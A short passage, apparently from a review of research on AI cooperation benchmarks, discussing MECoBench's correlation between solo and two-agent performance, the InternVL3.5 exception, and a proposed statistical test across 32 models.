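*MECoBench* (2026), which tests models that act in simulated environments, found a positive correlation between solo and two-agent performance. One model family, InternVL3.5, did well alone but struggled to cooperate. Like GPT-5.4's result in ALEM, this exception comes from a single benchmark. To show that such exceptions reflect a general weakness in cooperation, researchers would need to find the same models falling short on unrelated joint tasks.

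Running both the maze task and the free-help game on all 32 of Davidson and colleagues' models would give enough data for a partial correlation above about 0.35, with one capability control, to be statistically significant if the models were unrelated.
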